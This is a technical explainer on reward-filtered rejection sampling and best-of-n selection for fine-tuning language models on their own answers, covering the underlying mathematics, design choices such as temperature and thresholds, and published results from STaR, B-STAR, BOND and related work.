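# Reward-filtered rejection sampling for language model self-improvement

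## What is reward-filtered rejection sampling, and how does one round work?

Reward-filtered rejection sampling trains a language model on its own answers. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, a reward signal scores them, and researchers continue supervised training on the answers that score well. They usually then repeat the cycle with the improved model. The method is appealing mainly because good human solutions to hard problems are scarce and expensive, while a model needs only computing time to produce more answers.

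The training step is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a standard method for training agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, such as editing code and running it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the wider family of methods it belongs to, and defines self-improvement as a repeated loop that runs without continuing human annotation. This definition allows outside components such as reward models and test suites, as long as no person has to step in while the loop runs.

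### Models, training and rewards

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any text so far it gives a probability to every possible next token. Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of an answer y. The probability of the whole answer is the product

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

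Sampling an answer means drawing its tokens one at a time from these distributions, so the same prompt can give different answers on different draws. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. The network produces a raw score z for each candidate token, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z / temperature). If two tokens have scores one unit apart, the higher-scoring one is 2.7 times as likely as the other at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5.

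Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters to make an example answer y more probable given its prompt x. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of p(y | x), summed over all the examples. This calculation doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, so the model's own outputs, once filtered, can serve as a training set.

The filter's reward usually comes from either a reward model or a verifier. A reward model is a second network that gives an answer a numerical score, usually after training on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Such models are often wrong. The reward model in *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), trained on conversations with an assistant, picked the human favourite in 75% of held-out pairs. A verifier marks an answer right or wrong by comparing the final number with a known solution or, if the answer is a program, running it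 against a set of tests. Verifiers make fewer mistakes but exist only for tasks with checkable results, and checking the final number does not test the reasoning behind it.

### Where the name comes from

In computational statistics, rejection sampling is a technique for drawing from a distribution that is easy to evaluate but hard to sample. The statistician draws from a simpler distribution, the proposal, and keeps each draw with probability

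target density / (M × proposal density)

where M is a constant large enough that the ratio never exceeds one. The draws that survive follow the target distribution exactly. In the language-model version, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the analogy, the current model is the proposal, high-quality answers are the target, and the reward model does the rejecting.

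The analogy with textbook rejection sampling is loose, because the most common rule, best-of-n, has no constant M and no acceptance probability. It draws n answers to one prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, so whether an answer is kept depends on the other answers drawn. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure closer to the textbook method and shows how it relates to best-of-n. The procedure accepts an answer with probability exp((r − r_max) / β), where r is the answer's reward, r_max is the highest reward among the candidates not yet accepted, and β is a setting that should be higher when the reward model is less trusted. With β at 0.5, the value the paper mostly uses, an answer one point below the best is accepted about 14% of the time. The procedure accepts nearly every answer when β is very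 large, and becomes best-of-n as β approaches zero, when it accepts only the top answer. Liu and colleagues therefore treat best-of-n as the extreme case in which the trainer trusts the reward model completely, and they advise a small β only where the reward model is accurate.

### One round, step by step

For example, in *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) trained Google's PaLM 2 models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition math problems with known answers. In each round, the current model wrote 32 solutions per problem at temperature 0.7, for a total of 240,000. A verifier compared each final answer with the known one and discarded the mismatches. The researchers kept at most ten of the remaining solutions per problem, trained a model on those, and used it to write the next round's solutions.

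The first step is to choose the prompts. Lambert notes that the simplest choice is to reuse the prompts from earlier supervised training, though this risks some overfitting. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) describes a more selective procedure for models that control physical agents. The base model tries each prompt k times, and the prompts are classified as easy (every attempt correct), uncertain (some correct) or hard (none correct). The training set includes the uncertain prompts and a limited share of the easy ones. It excludes the hard ones because they are considered too difficult for the model early in training.

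Next, the model samples answers, a reward model or verifier scores them, and a selection rule determines which to keep. With a reward model, the rule is usually best-of-n or a threshold filter, which keeps every answer whose reward reaches a set level. With a verifier, the basic rule is to keep correct answers, though filters for agents have come to include many more conditions. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a weather-reporting agent, an attempt qualifies only if its answer earns full credit, the agent called the tool that the question requires, the infrastructure did not fail, and the final block holds a valid answer with finite numbers. An attempt still qualifies if the agent breaks its own code and then repairs it. At most two attempts per question go into the training set, with preference for fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. The model therefore learns a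 concise style along with the skill, because these tie-breaks favor short correct attempts over long-winded ones.

Many of the solutions that pass the filter are near copies of each other. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew 100 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On average, 53.3 of the 100 were correct, but those contained only 5.25 distinct lists of equations. Even this overstates the variety, because the count treats 3+4=7 and 4+3=7 as different. Yuan and colleagues kept one solution per distinct list. Training on all the correct solutions gave similar accuracy, slightly worse for three of the four models they compared, and took much longer.

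The last step is to fine-tune the model on the selected pairs. The loss covers only the answer tokens, so the model learns to write the answer and not to reproduce the prompt. The cycle can then start again.

### Selecting answers for users and selecting them for training

A service can also use best-of-n outside training by drawing n answers to a user's question, scoring them and showing only the highest-scoring one. Lambert points out that this leaves the model unchanged, and that related techniques often power the "Pro" tiers of chat products. The service has to generate n answers for every question.

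Using best-of-n to make training data moves the computation of sampling and scoring n answers to the training stage. The aim is a model whose single answer is about as good as the old model's best of n. Dong and colleagues describe their method as a cycle in which the model is trained to imitate its own best-of-n answers, its average answer improves, and the improved model's best of n then provides better answers to imitate.

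The same filter works on answers that another model wrote, but the procedure is then distillation, which transfers ability from a teacher model to a student. In *Marathoner* (2026), the teacher, Kimi K3, attempted 53,000 tasks inside three agent programs. A verifier kept the 40,820 attempts that passed every unit test, and a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on them. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open chat models, combines self-training with distillation. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, wrote and filtered answers, and the smaller models also trained on the answers it kept. In *ActICL* (2026), on agents that learn from examples in text and images, each model trains only on its own attempts. The stated reason is to keep the training examples within what that model can already do.

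### What four samples yield

The filter keeps more answers for some prompts than for others. Suppose the verifier makes no mistakes, the base model writes n = 4 answers per prompt, and the prompts fall into three equally large groups that the model solves 90%, 20% and 2% of the time. If each answer has probability p of being correct, a prompt gets 4p correct answers on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

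| Chance that one answer is correct | Average correct out of 4 | Chance of at least one correct | Share of training set if all correct answers stay | Share if one per prompt stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.6 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 59% | 18% | 35% |
| 2% | 0.08 | 8% | 2% | 5% |

The acceptance rate, the share of all sampled answers that pass, is 37% here, and four fifths of the passing answers come from prompts the model could already solve nearly every time. Keeping one answer per prompt reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. In the hardest group, 92 of every 100 prompts produce no passing answer, so no selection rule can help with them. Only more samples or a better base model can. Drawing 64 samples instead of four raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer from 8% to 73% on a prompt the model solves 2% of the time.

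This limit is called coverage, which is how likely the base model is to produce at least one good answer among the samples drawn. *STaR* (2022), an early form of the loop for reasoning problems, needed a starting model that performed above chance, and GPT-2 was too weak to get the loop started even on arithmetic. In *Zephyrus-R1*, a stronger base model had a higher acceptance rate on the same kind of task. A model with 4 billion parameters earned full credit with the required tool in 31.7% of its attempts, compared with 55.0% for a model with 27 billion.

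### Design choices

More samples help, but each extra one helps less. Dong and colleagues note that if rewards are bounded, the advantage of the best of n answers over the average answer has an upper limit that grows only with the square root of log n. Going from 8 samples to 32 raises that limit by 29%. In their runs, the trained model's average reward rose from a starting point of 0.77 to 2.18 with 8 samples, 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32, so 8 samples were enough for most of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues found that variety also levels off. Doubling from 50 samples to 100 raised the number of distinct solutions per problem only from 3.9 to 5.3. Where each answer is a long chain of reasoning, developers may use very few samples. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a vision-language model for physical tasks, uses n = 4.

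Raising the sampling temperature makes answers more varied but less reliable. Yuan and colleagues' largest model, with 33 billion parameters, had nearly memorised its training problems. At temperature 0.7 it averaged 88.7 correct attempts out of 100 but only 2.78 distinct solutions; at 1.0 it averaged 82.4 correct attempts and 4.77 distinct solutions. The right temperature also depends on n, because a large batch can contain more failures and still include a good answer. Dong and colleagues found that with 8 samples, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 cut the average reward of the winning answer, before any training, from 3.41 to 2.48. Drawing 32 samples at the higher temperature brought it back to 3.43, and the model trained on those answers used more varied language. For the chat model in *Llama 2*, after reinforcement learning, the best temperature for 10 to 100 samples was 1.2 to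 1.3. Mixing several temperatures within a batch can also help, since harder questions are less likely to share a good setting. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that mixing improves the chance of at least one correct answer, but usually only modestly compared with a single temperature suited to the number of samples.

A trainer with a reward model must also decide whether to rank answers within each prompt or across the whole collection. Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts and four answers each. The highest rewards for the five prompts are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and best-of-n keeps those five answers. If the trainer instead keeps the five highest-scoring answers overall, the third prompt contributes two, because its second-best answer scored 0.7, and the fifth contributes none. Selecting across the whole collection raises the training set's average score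 but narrows its range of prompts. It also requires scores on different prompts to be comparable, which is doubtful for a reward model trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. This is one reason Dong and colleagues rank within each prompt.

With a verifier, the corresponding decision is whether to keep one correct answer per prompt, all of them, or a capped number. Keeping all of them gives the most data but skews it most towards easy prompts, so Singh and colleagues compromised with a cap of ten. On the same 5,000 or so problems, their full procedure did better than training on a single random correct answer per problem. However, the full procedure ran for several rounds and the single-answer version for only one, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the additional answers.

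In the second round, the latest model always writes the new answers, but fine-tuning can either continue from that model or restart from the original one. Singh and colleagues tried both on programming problems. Accuracy was about the same on the problem set they trained on, but the restarted model did substantially better on a separate programming test, presumably because it had drifted less from the original. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, argue that restarting does not scale to large or streaming datasets. They prefer to continue, and also carry over the internal state of the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters. Their mathematics experiments trained only on MATH problems, and the results on GSM8K, a separate test, depended on the filter. With a verifier alone, restarting, continuing, and continuing with the optimiser's state scored 40.5%, 42.8% and 44.0%.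 With a reward model added to the verifier, the scores were nearly equal, at 46.3%, 46.6% and 46.8%. On MATH itself, the three methods stayed within 1.5 points of each other under either filter. On programming, with a verifier alone, continuing with the optimiser's state scored highest, at 17.3% against 14.5% for restarting. The evidence on abilities outside the training task is therefore mixed, since restarting did better than continuing on Singh and colleagues' separate programming test but slightly or clearly worse on GSM8K, depending on the filter. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* restarts, retraining from the clean pre-training checkpoint on answers that a later, reinforcement-trained version wrote.

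Singh and colleagues found that repeated rounds worked slightly better than one large round. A model trained on a single round with three times as many sampled solutions solved 40.3% of the MATH test problems, against 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. This small advantage fits the arithmetic above, because a better model writes correct answers to some prompts on which its predecessor had none.

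### Changing the settings as the model improves

Most of these projects keep the temperature and the reward threshold fixed. Zeng and colleagues asked whether the best values change during training. They trained Mistral-7B on MATH problems for nine rounds, sampling 64 answers per problem. Each answer's reward combined a verifier's mark on the final result with a score from a process reward model, which grades the individual steps of a solution. They added answers with rewards above a threshold to the training set. Because the step grades also counted, an answer with a wrong final result could sometimes pass.

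To compare settings they defined a balance score for each problem. If the filter selects m answers, of which c are correct and different from each other, and the trainer would like about c* correct answers per problem, then

balance score = min(c / c*, 1) × c / m

The first factor lowers the score when too few good answers are selected, and the second lowers it when bad ones are included. With c* set to 6, as in the mathematics runs, selecting two answers that are both correct scores 0.33, selecting all 64 when 16 are correct scores 0.25, and selecting eight of which six are correct scores 0.75. Before each round, the B-STAR method tries a grid of temperatures and thresholds on 600 problems and uses the pair with the highest average score.

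The chosen temperature was 0.5 in the first round and 0.8 in the second. It reached 1.1 by the fifth and stayed there except for one dip. The threshold was 0 in the first round and a looser −0.1 after that. Zeng and colleagues argue that a weak model needs low-temperature sampling to produce correct answers, while a stronger model produces plenty of them but lacks variety.

B-STAR, which adjusts both temperature and threshold during training, reached 53.8% accuracy on GSM8K and 27.8% on MATH. The same kind of training with a fixed temperature of 1.0 and a fixed threshold of 0 reached 46.8% and 23.2%. Adjusting only the temperature gave 53.1% and 25.0%; adjusting only the threshold gave 49.1% and 24.6%. Using B-STAR's final settings from the first round onwards gave only 40.4% and 18.2%, worse than the ordinary fixed settings, so the benefit came from changing the settings during training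 and not from their final values. With Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger starting model, B-STAR's lead over the best alternative shrank to 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH, or five of the 500 MATH test problems.

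## What does selection do to the distribution of answers?

Selection adds no answers that the base model couldn't already write. It multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, which is higher for answers with higher rewards. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n and the usual target of reinforcement learning from human feedback both have this form, and differ only in how the weight depends on the reward. A threshold filter also has this form. In this section, "better" means better by the reward used for selection, which may not match real quality.

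### Best-of-n as the highest of n percentiles

Fix one prompt and replace each answer's reward with its percentile u, the share of the base model's answers to that prompt that score lower. An answer at u = 0.9 beats 90% of them. If no two answers tie, the percentile of a random answer is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever scale the rewards use. Best-of-n then amounts to drawing n uniform numbers and keeping the largest. The largest falls below u only if all n do, so its distribution function is

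P(largest ≤ u) = uⁿ

The derivative, n uⁿ⁻¹, is the density of the winning percentile. A single random answer has density 1 everywhere, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 8, the very best answers become eight times as likely, those at the 74th percentile stay about as likely, and the median answer becomes one sixteenth as likely.

The win rate is the chance that an answer selected by best-of-n beats a fresh answer from the base model. It equals the selected answer's average percentile, n/(n + 1). The n candidates and the fresh answer are each equally likely to be the best, so the fresh answer wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

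KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the distribution. For a new distribution q and the base model p,

KL(q‖p) = average of log(q(y | x) / p(y | x)) over answers y drawn from q

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For best-of-n, the density ratio is n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u under best-of-n. That average is −1/n, so the divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

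| n | Win rate against the base model | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 |

### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Many papers treated log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound, and that n/(n + 1) is also an upper bound on the win rate. The derivation above treats answers as points on a continuous scale, but a language model's answers are discrete, so it can write the same one twice.

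Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the good output's probability rises from one half towards one, so it can at most double, and the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 8, the true divergence is 0.67 and the formula gives 1.20. At n = 1,000, the formula gives 5.91. The win rate also levels off at 75%, below its bound, because half of the opponent's draws are the good output and tie.

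The general proof uses the same idea. Each real answer occupies an interval of percentiles whose width is its probability under the base model. Best-of-n gives the interval a single weight, the average of n uⁿ⁻¹ over the percentiles u in it. The KL divergence is the average of w log w over the weights w. Because w log w is convex, replacing the weights within each interval with their average cannot increase the divergence.

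The mistake persisted because the formula is nearly exact for long answers. If no single answer has probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 8 and δ of one in a million, that is about 0.0001 nats. The formula becomes inaccurate when the model has few plausible answers. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was loose once n reached about 20. If anything, published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-n moves a model.

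### A threshold filter conditions on acceptance

A threshold filter has a simpler effect. Let a be the acceptance rate on a given prompt. An accepted answer has the probability that the base model gave it, divided by a:

q(y | x) = p(y | x) / a if the answer passes, and 0 otherwise

Accepted answers follow the base model's distribution conditional on acceptance. If a is the acceptance rate, each accepted answer becomes 1/a times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the base model is log(1/a). Without ties, the win rate against the base model is 1 − a/2, because an accepted answer beats all the answers that fail and, on average, half of those that pass.

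With a perfect verifier, a is the model's success rate on the prompt. In the three groups of prompts from the earlier example, with success rates of 90%, 20% and 2%, conditioning on a correct answer shifts the answer distribution by 0.11, 1.61 and 3.91 nats, respectively. The hardest prompts require by far the largest change in the model and yield the fewest correct answers to train on.

For a continuous reward without ties, best-of-n achieves a higher win rate than filtering at the same divergence. Keeping the top quarter of answers gives a win rate of 87.5% at 1.39 nats. Best-of-7 reaches the same win rate at 1.09 nats, and best-of-10 reaches 90.9% at 1.40 nats. The filter is less efficient because it makes every answer in the top quarter four times as likely, from the best to the one just inside the cutoff, and removes even those just outside. Best-of-n instead increases the weight smoothly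 as the reward rises.

However, the filter needs only four draws on average for each answer it keeps, while best-of-7 needs seven. Beirami and colleagues accordingly judge sampling until an answer reaches a reward threshold to be more effective for raising reward with a fixed amount of compute, and best-of-n to be better for staying close to the base model.

Best-of-n also comes close to the highest win rate that any method can achieve at a given KL divergence. Gui and colleagues show that the optimal method uses weights proportional to exp(cu), where the constant c sets how far the distribution moves. Reaching an 87.5% win rate with these weights takes about 1.08 nats, only slightly less than with best-of-7. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a different analysis to show that best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to constant or logarithmic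 factors, but not for expected reward.

### The exponentially tilted distribution

Win rate counts how often the selected answer is better, and ignores by how much. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually aims at the size of the reward instead. It looks for the distribution q that maximises

average reward under q − β × KL(q‖p)

where β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The solution is the exponentially tilted distribution,

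q*(y | x) = p(y | x) × exp(r / β) / Z

where r is the answer's reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute q* into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(q‖q*). Only the last part depends on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at q = q*. Here β acts on rewards as the sampling temperature acts on token scores. A very large β leaves the base model unchanged, and a β near zero concentrates all the probability on the highest-scoring answer.

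If the base model's rewards on a prompt follow a bell curve, each method raises the average reward by the following number of standard deviations.

| Method | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top quarter | 1.39 | 87.5% | 1.27 |
| Best-of-7 | 1.09 | 87.5% | 1.35 |
| Exponential tilt with β = 0.68 standard deviations | 1.09 | 85.2% | 1.48 |

For the same divergence, the tilt gains more reward on average than best-of-n but wins slightly less often. This is because it favours exceptional answers more strongly. Its weights keep growing with the reward, while the weight under best-of-n can never exceed n.

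Best-of-n is itself a tilt, with log u in place of the original reward. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weight uⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) log u), so best-of-n is the exact optimum of the penalised objective for that reward when β is 1/(n − 1). The logarithm is much steeper at the bottom than at the top. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to log u, while moving from the 90th to the 99th adds only 0.1. Best-of-n therefore works mainly by avoiding bad answers. It also depends only on how the reward ranks the answers, so stretching or squeezing the reward scale has no effect. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these properties make a faulty reward model harder to exploit.

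For the original reward, the two distributions coincide only in special cases. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) sets their densities equal, which requires log u to be linear in the reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the distributions become equivalent for very long answers if n grows exponentially with answer length. For practical values of n, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n by a tilt, under strong assumptions. The tilt's β shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(log n), so even a large increase in n strengthens the tilt only a little.

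### How to sample from the tilt

The tilted distribution has a simple formula but is hard to sample from. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that the tilted probability of the next token depends on the rewards of every possible continuation. The number of continuations grows exponentially with length. Practical methods therefore generate whole answers with the base model and select among them.

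Textbook rejection sampling does this exactly, with the base model as the proposal and the tilt as the target. The ratio of target to proposal is exp(r/β)/Z, and M is its largest value, exp(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest reward any answer can get. Dividing one by the other yields the acceptance probability given earlier,

exp((r − r_max) / β)

The unknown Z cancels. An answer appears in the output with probability proportional to p(y | x) × exp((r − r_max)/β). Since r_max is the same for every answer, this is the tilted distribution.

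The drawback is that the sampler can need many draws to accept an answer. If the best possible answer scores five points above a typical one and β is 0.5, the sampler accepts a typical answer about once in 22,000 draws. The value of r_max is also unknown in advance. Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO), the method of Liu and colleagues, replaces it with the highest reward among 64 sampled answers and keeps eight of them. The result approaches the true tilt only as the number of candidates grows without limit. At β near zero, RSO with these settings keeps the top eight of the 64, much like a threshold filter with an acceptance rate of one eighth.

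RSO then trains on pairs of the surviving answers, with the reward model marking the better one, rather than imitating them. To isolate the effect of the sampling step, Liu and colleagues compared it with drawing pairs straight from the base model, using the same loss. Sampling closer to the tilted distribution helped in every case, but sometimes only slightly. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 770-million-parameter model, the share of outputs that a larger language model preferred to the reference summary rose from 69.0% to 71.9%. With an 11-billion-parameter model, the share rose only from 85.7% to 86.0% on summaries, but from 66.8% to 70.3% on dialogue.

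Soft best-of-n is simpler. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). If three answers have rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and β is 0.5, it picks them 2%, 12% and 87% of the time. Like RSO, it approaches ordinary best-of-n as β goes to zero. For a fixed β, its output distribution approaches the tilt as n grows.

With few samples, soft best-of-n can't move as far from the base model as the tilt might require. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds its KL divergence from the base model by log(n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/β))), where R is the range of the rewards. This bound is never more than log n. For large n it approaches R/β, which can be well above the true divergence. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) derives a tighter bound that accounts for the distribution of the base model's rewards. Adding random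 noise to the rewards before picking the highest softens the selection in a similar way. In *ExpBoN* (2026), which uses exponentially distributed noise, the divergence is at most the smaller of log n and R²/(2λ²), where λ is the scale of the noise.

Khalaf and colleagues soften best-of-n by making n random. Their best-of-Poisson method draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. Averaging n uⁿ⁻¹ over the random n gives the weight (μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1)), which is nearly exponential in u. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence exceeds that of the exponential tilt with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats. This bound covers any reward that the trainer first converts to percentiles, but not raw scores with long tails.

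### Fine-tuning copies the selected distribution into the model

Call the distribution of selected answers q and the model in training m. The fine-tuning loss, the average of −log m(y | x) over answers drawn from q, equals

entropy of q + KL(q‖m)

The entropy measures how spread out q is and doesn't depend on m, so training minimises the KL divergence from q to the model. A flexible enough model with unlimited data would reach q exactly. This holds for any selection rule, so a model trained on threshold-filtered answers moves towards the conditional distribution, and a model trained on tilted samples moves towards the tilted distribution.

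If every round copied q perfectly, two rounds of best-of-n would equal best-of-n² from the original model, because raising uⁿ to the power n gives the distribution function for n² draws. Three rounds of best-of-8 would equal best-of-512, at up to 5.24 nats from the starting model. With a fixed threshold, every answer would pass after one perfect round, so a second round would change nothing. When later rounds with a fixed verifier do help, as in the PaLM 2 experiments, the gain must come from what earlier rounds failed to copy or from learning that carries over between prompts.

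In practice, the trained model m doesn't match q exactly, so the result depends on which direction of the KL divergence training minimises. KL(q‖m) is large when the model assigns little probability to answers that q often produces. Minimising it tends to make a model that can't match q spread its probability over all of those answers, leaving some on mediocre ones. The reverse divergence, KL(m‖q), is large when the model often produces answers that q rarely does. Minimising it concentrates the model on a narrower set of good answers, at the risk of losing variety.

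BOND minimises a weighted sum of the forward and reverse divergences. Minimising the forward divergence amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n answers. Minimising the reverse divergence requires answers from the model in training and an estimate of each answer's percentile u, and the gradient has the form of a reinforcement learning gradient with log u as the reward. Sessa and colleagues tested the combination on news summarisation with n = 8. Ordinary fine-tuning alone lagged in reward percentile, while an equal mix did about as well as the reverse divergence alone and stayed close to the best-of-n distribution by both divergences.

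Since a large n takes a lot of compute, the practical version of BOND repeatedly imitates the best of two answers from a slowly updated copy of the model. For each prompt it draws one answer from the model in training and two from the copy, and penalises the model's answer by log 16 if it scores below both of the copy's. The constant is chosen so that the average penalty is right for a median answer. A median answer loses to both with probability one quarter, so its average penalty is a quarter of log 16, or log 2, which matches log u = −log 2 at the median. Google used this version to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

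Variational best-of-n uses only the reverse divergence. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) estimate the percentiles once, before training, from a few hundred base-model answers per prompt. Raising n then requires no further samples, because n is only a number in the objective. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n answers, using a GPT-2 model that writes positive film reviews and n between 10 and 600. The fine-tuned model moved too far from the base model for the reward it gained. If it had copied the best-of-n distribution perfectly, it would have matched best-of-n's favourable trade-off between reward and distance from the base model, so the shortfall comes from the training step rather than the selection rule.

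BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, keeps the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best of n answers and adds a term that also uses the worst. Under the best-of-n distribution, the log of the weight n uⁿ⁻¹ is higher for the best answer than for the worst by an average of

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

which is about 18 for n = 8. The added term trains the model to reproduce this known gap, so the trainer doesn't have to tune how strongly to separate the two answers. On a dialogue task with n = 8, Gui and colleagues report a much higher win rate than other training methods at a similar change in answer length, a trait that the training was not meant to affect.

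The methods have not ranked consistently across experiments. Each team tested different tasks and models, and each found its own method ahead. In Amini and colleagues' film-review test, of the trained models that no other model beat on both win rate and KL divergence, 50% came from variational best-of-n and 4% from BoNBoN. In both of Amini and colleagues' experiments, drawing n answers and keeping the best still did better than any model trained to imitate it.

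## How much have models gained from it?

Published gains from rejection-sampling fine-tuning range from nothing to 36 points, largely because studies measure from different starting points. Many compare the trained model with the same model before fine-tuning, so the gain includes everything that fine-tuning does, such as teaching the format of the task. Others compare it with a model trained on human-written solutions, which is the useful comparison for a developer who could pay people to write more. Few studies isolate the filter's effect, which requires training another copy of the model in the same way on unfiltered answers.

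### Reasoning and mathematics with a verifier

The loop was in use before it was applied to language models. In 2017 Anthony, Tian and Barber introduced expert iteration, in which a neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a slower and stronger expert. The expert is the same network with a tree search added, which examines many possible continuations before choosing one. Once the apprentice can make the expert's choices without searching, adding search to it gives a better expert, and the cycle repeats. Singh and colleagues place their method in this family, with repeated sampling in place of the tree search. *STaR* names expert iteration as its inspiration but notes that its own "expert" is only a check against the known answer, and that this check stays the same from round to round.

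The STaR experiments used GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. In each round, the model wrote one worked solution per question, always choosing the most probable next token. The researchers kept the solutions with correct final answers and retrained the original model on them. This loop stalls when the model stops solving new training problems.

STaR gets past this point by supplying the answer. For each question the model failed, STaR marks the correct answer in the prompt as a hint and has the model justify it. In one question, about where a shopper puts grapes just before checking out, the hint marks "grocery cart" among five options. If the model's explanation leads to that answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had found the answer unaided.

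The main tests were CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and the GSM8K word problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No training, worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned to give the known answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
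| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

The gain on CommonsenseQA is 35.9 points over the untrained model but only 12.5 over the model fine-tuned on the known answers. The second comparison is fairer because both models learned from the same questions and answer key. Reward-filtered training brought GPT-J level with a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0%.

The benefit of supplying the answer varied widely. On CommonsenseQA it added 3.7 points in the version shown above, and 9.0 points in a version that left the worked examples out of the training prompts. On GSM8K it added 0.6 points after ten further rounds, and only 0.5% of the training problems entered the training set this way. On arithmetic it mainly made learning faster. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round, whereas without the answers the model had to become good at adding numbers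 of one length before it made progress on the next.

Singh and colleagues later tried the trick but dropped it because their preliminary experiments produced many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning. They instead drew more samples at a higher temperature. *STaR* had already tried that, at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, and found that it made GPT-J worse because the model reached more correct answers through bad reasoning. The two findings probably differ because of the models. When sampled at a high temperature, a weak model gets many of its correct answers by luck, while a stronger one gets more of them by solving the problem.

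Yuan and colleagues measured how much adding model-generated solutions improves on training with human-written ones alone. They first fine-tuned each model on GSM8K's human solutions, then sampled 100 solutions per problem from the fine-tuned model. Finally, they trained the original model on the human solutions plus the distinct correct samples.

| Model | Human solutions only | Human solutions plus the model's own | Gain |
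|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 5.8 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 5.9 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 6.1 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 4.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | −0.1 |

Even three samples per problem raised scores by about 2 points. The largest model gained nothing. Yuan and colleagues think it had nearly memorised the training problems, so its solutions lacked variety. They add that another sampling setting might have worked, so the result doesn't rule out gains for large models.

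Yuan and colleagues also pooled the filtered solutions of several models, which gave about 13 distinct solutions per problem instead of five. Trained on this pool, LLaMA-7B reached 49.3%, 7.6 points more than with its own solutions alone. LLaMA2-13B reached 55.4%, only 0.6 points more. The smaller model learned partly from stronger models' solutions, so much of its additional gain is distillation rather than self-improvement.

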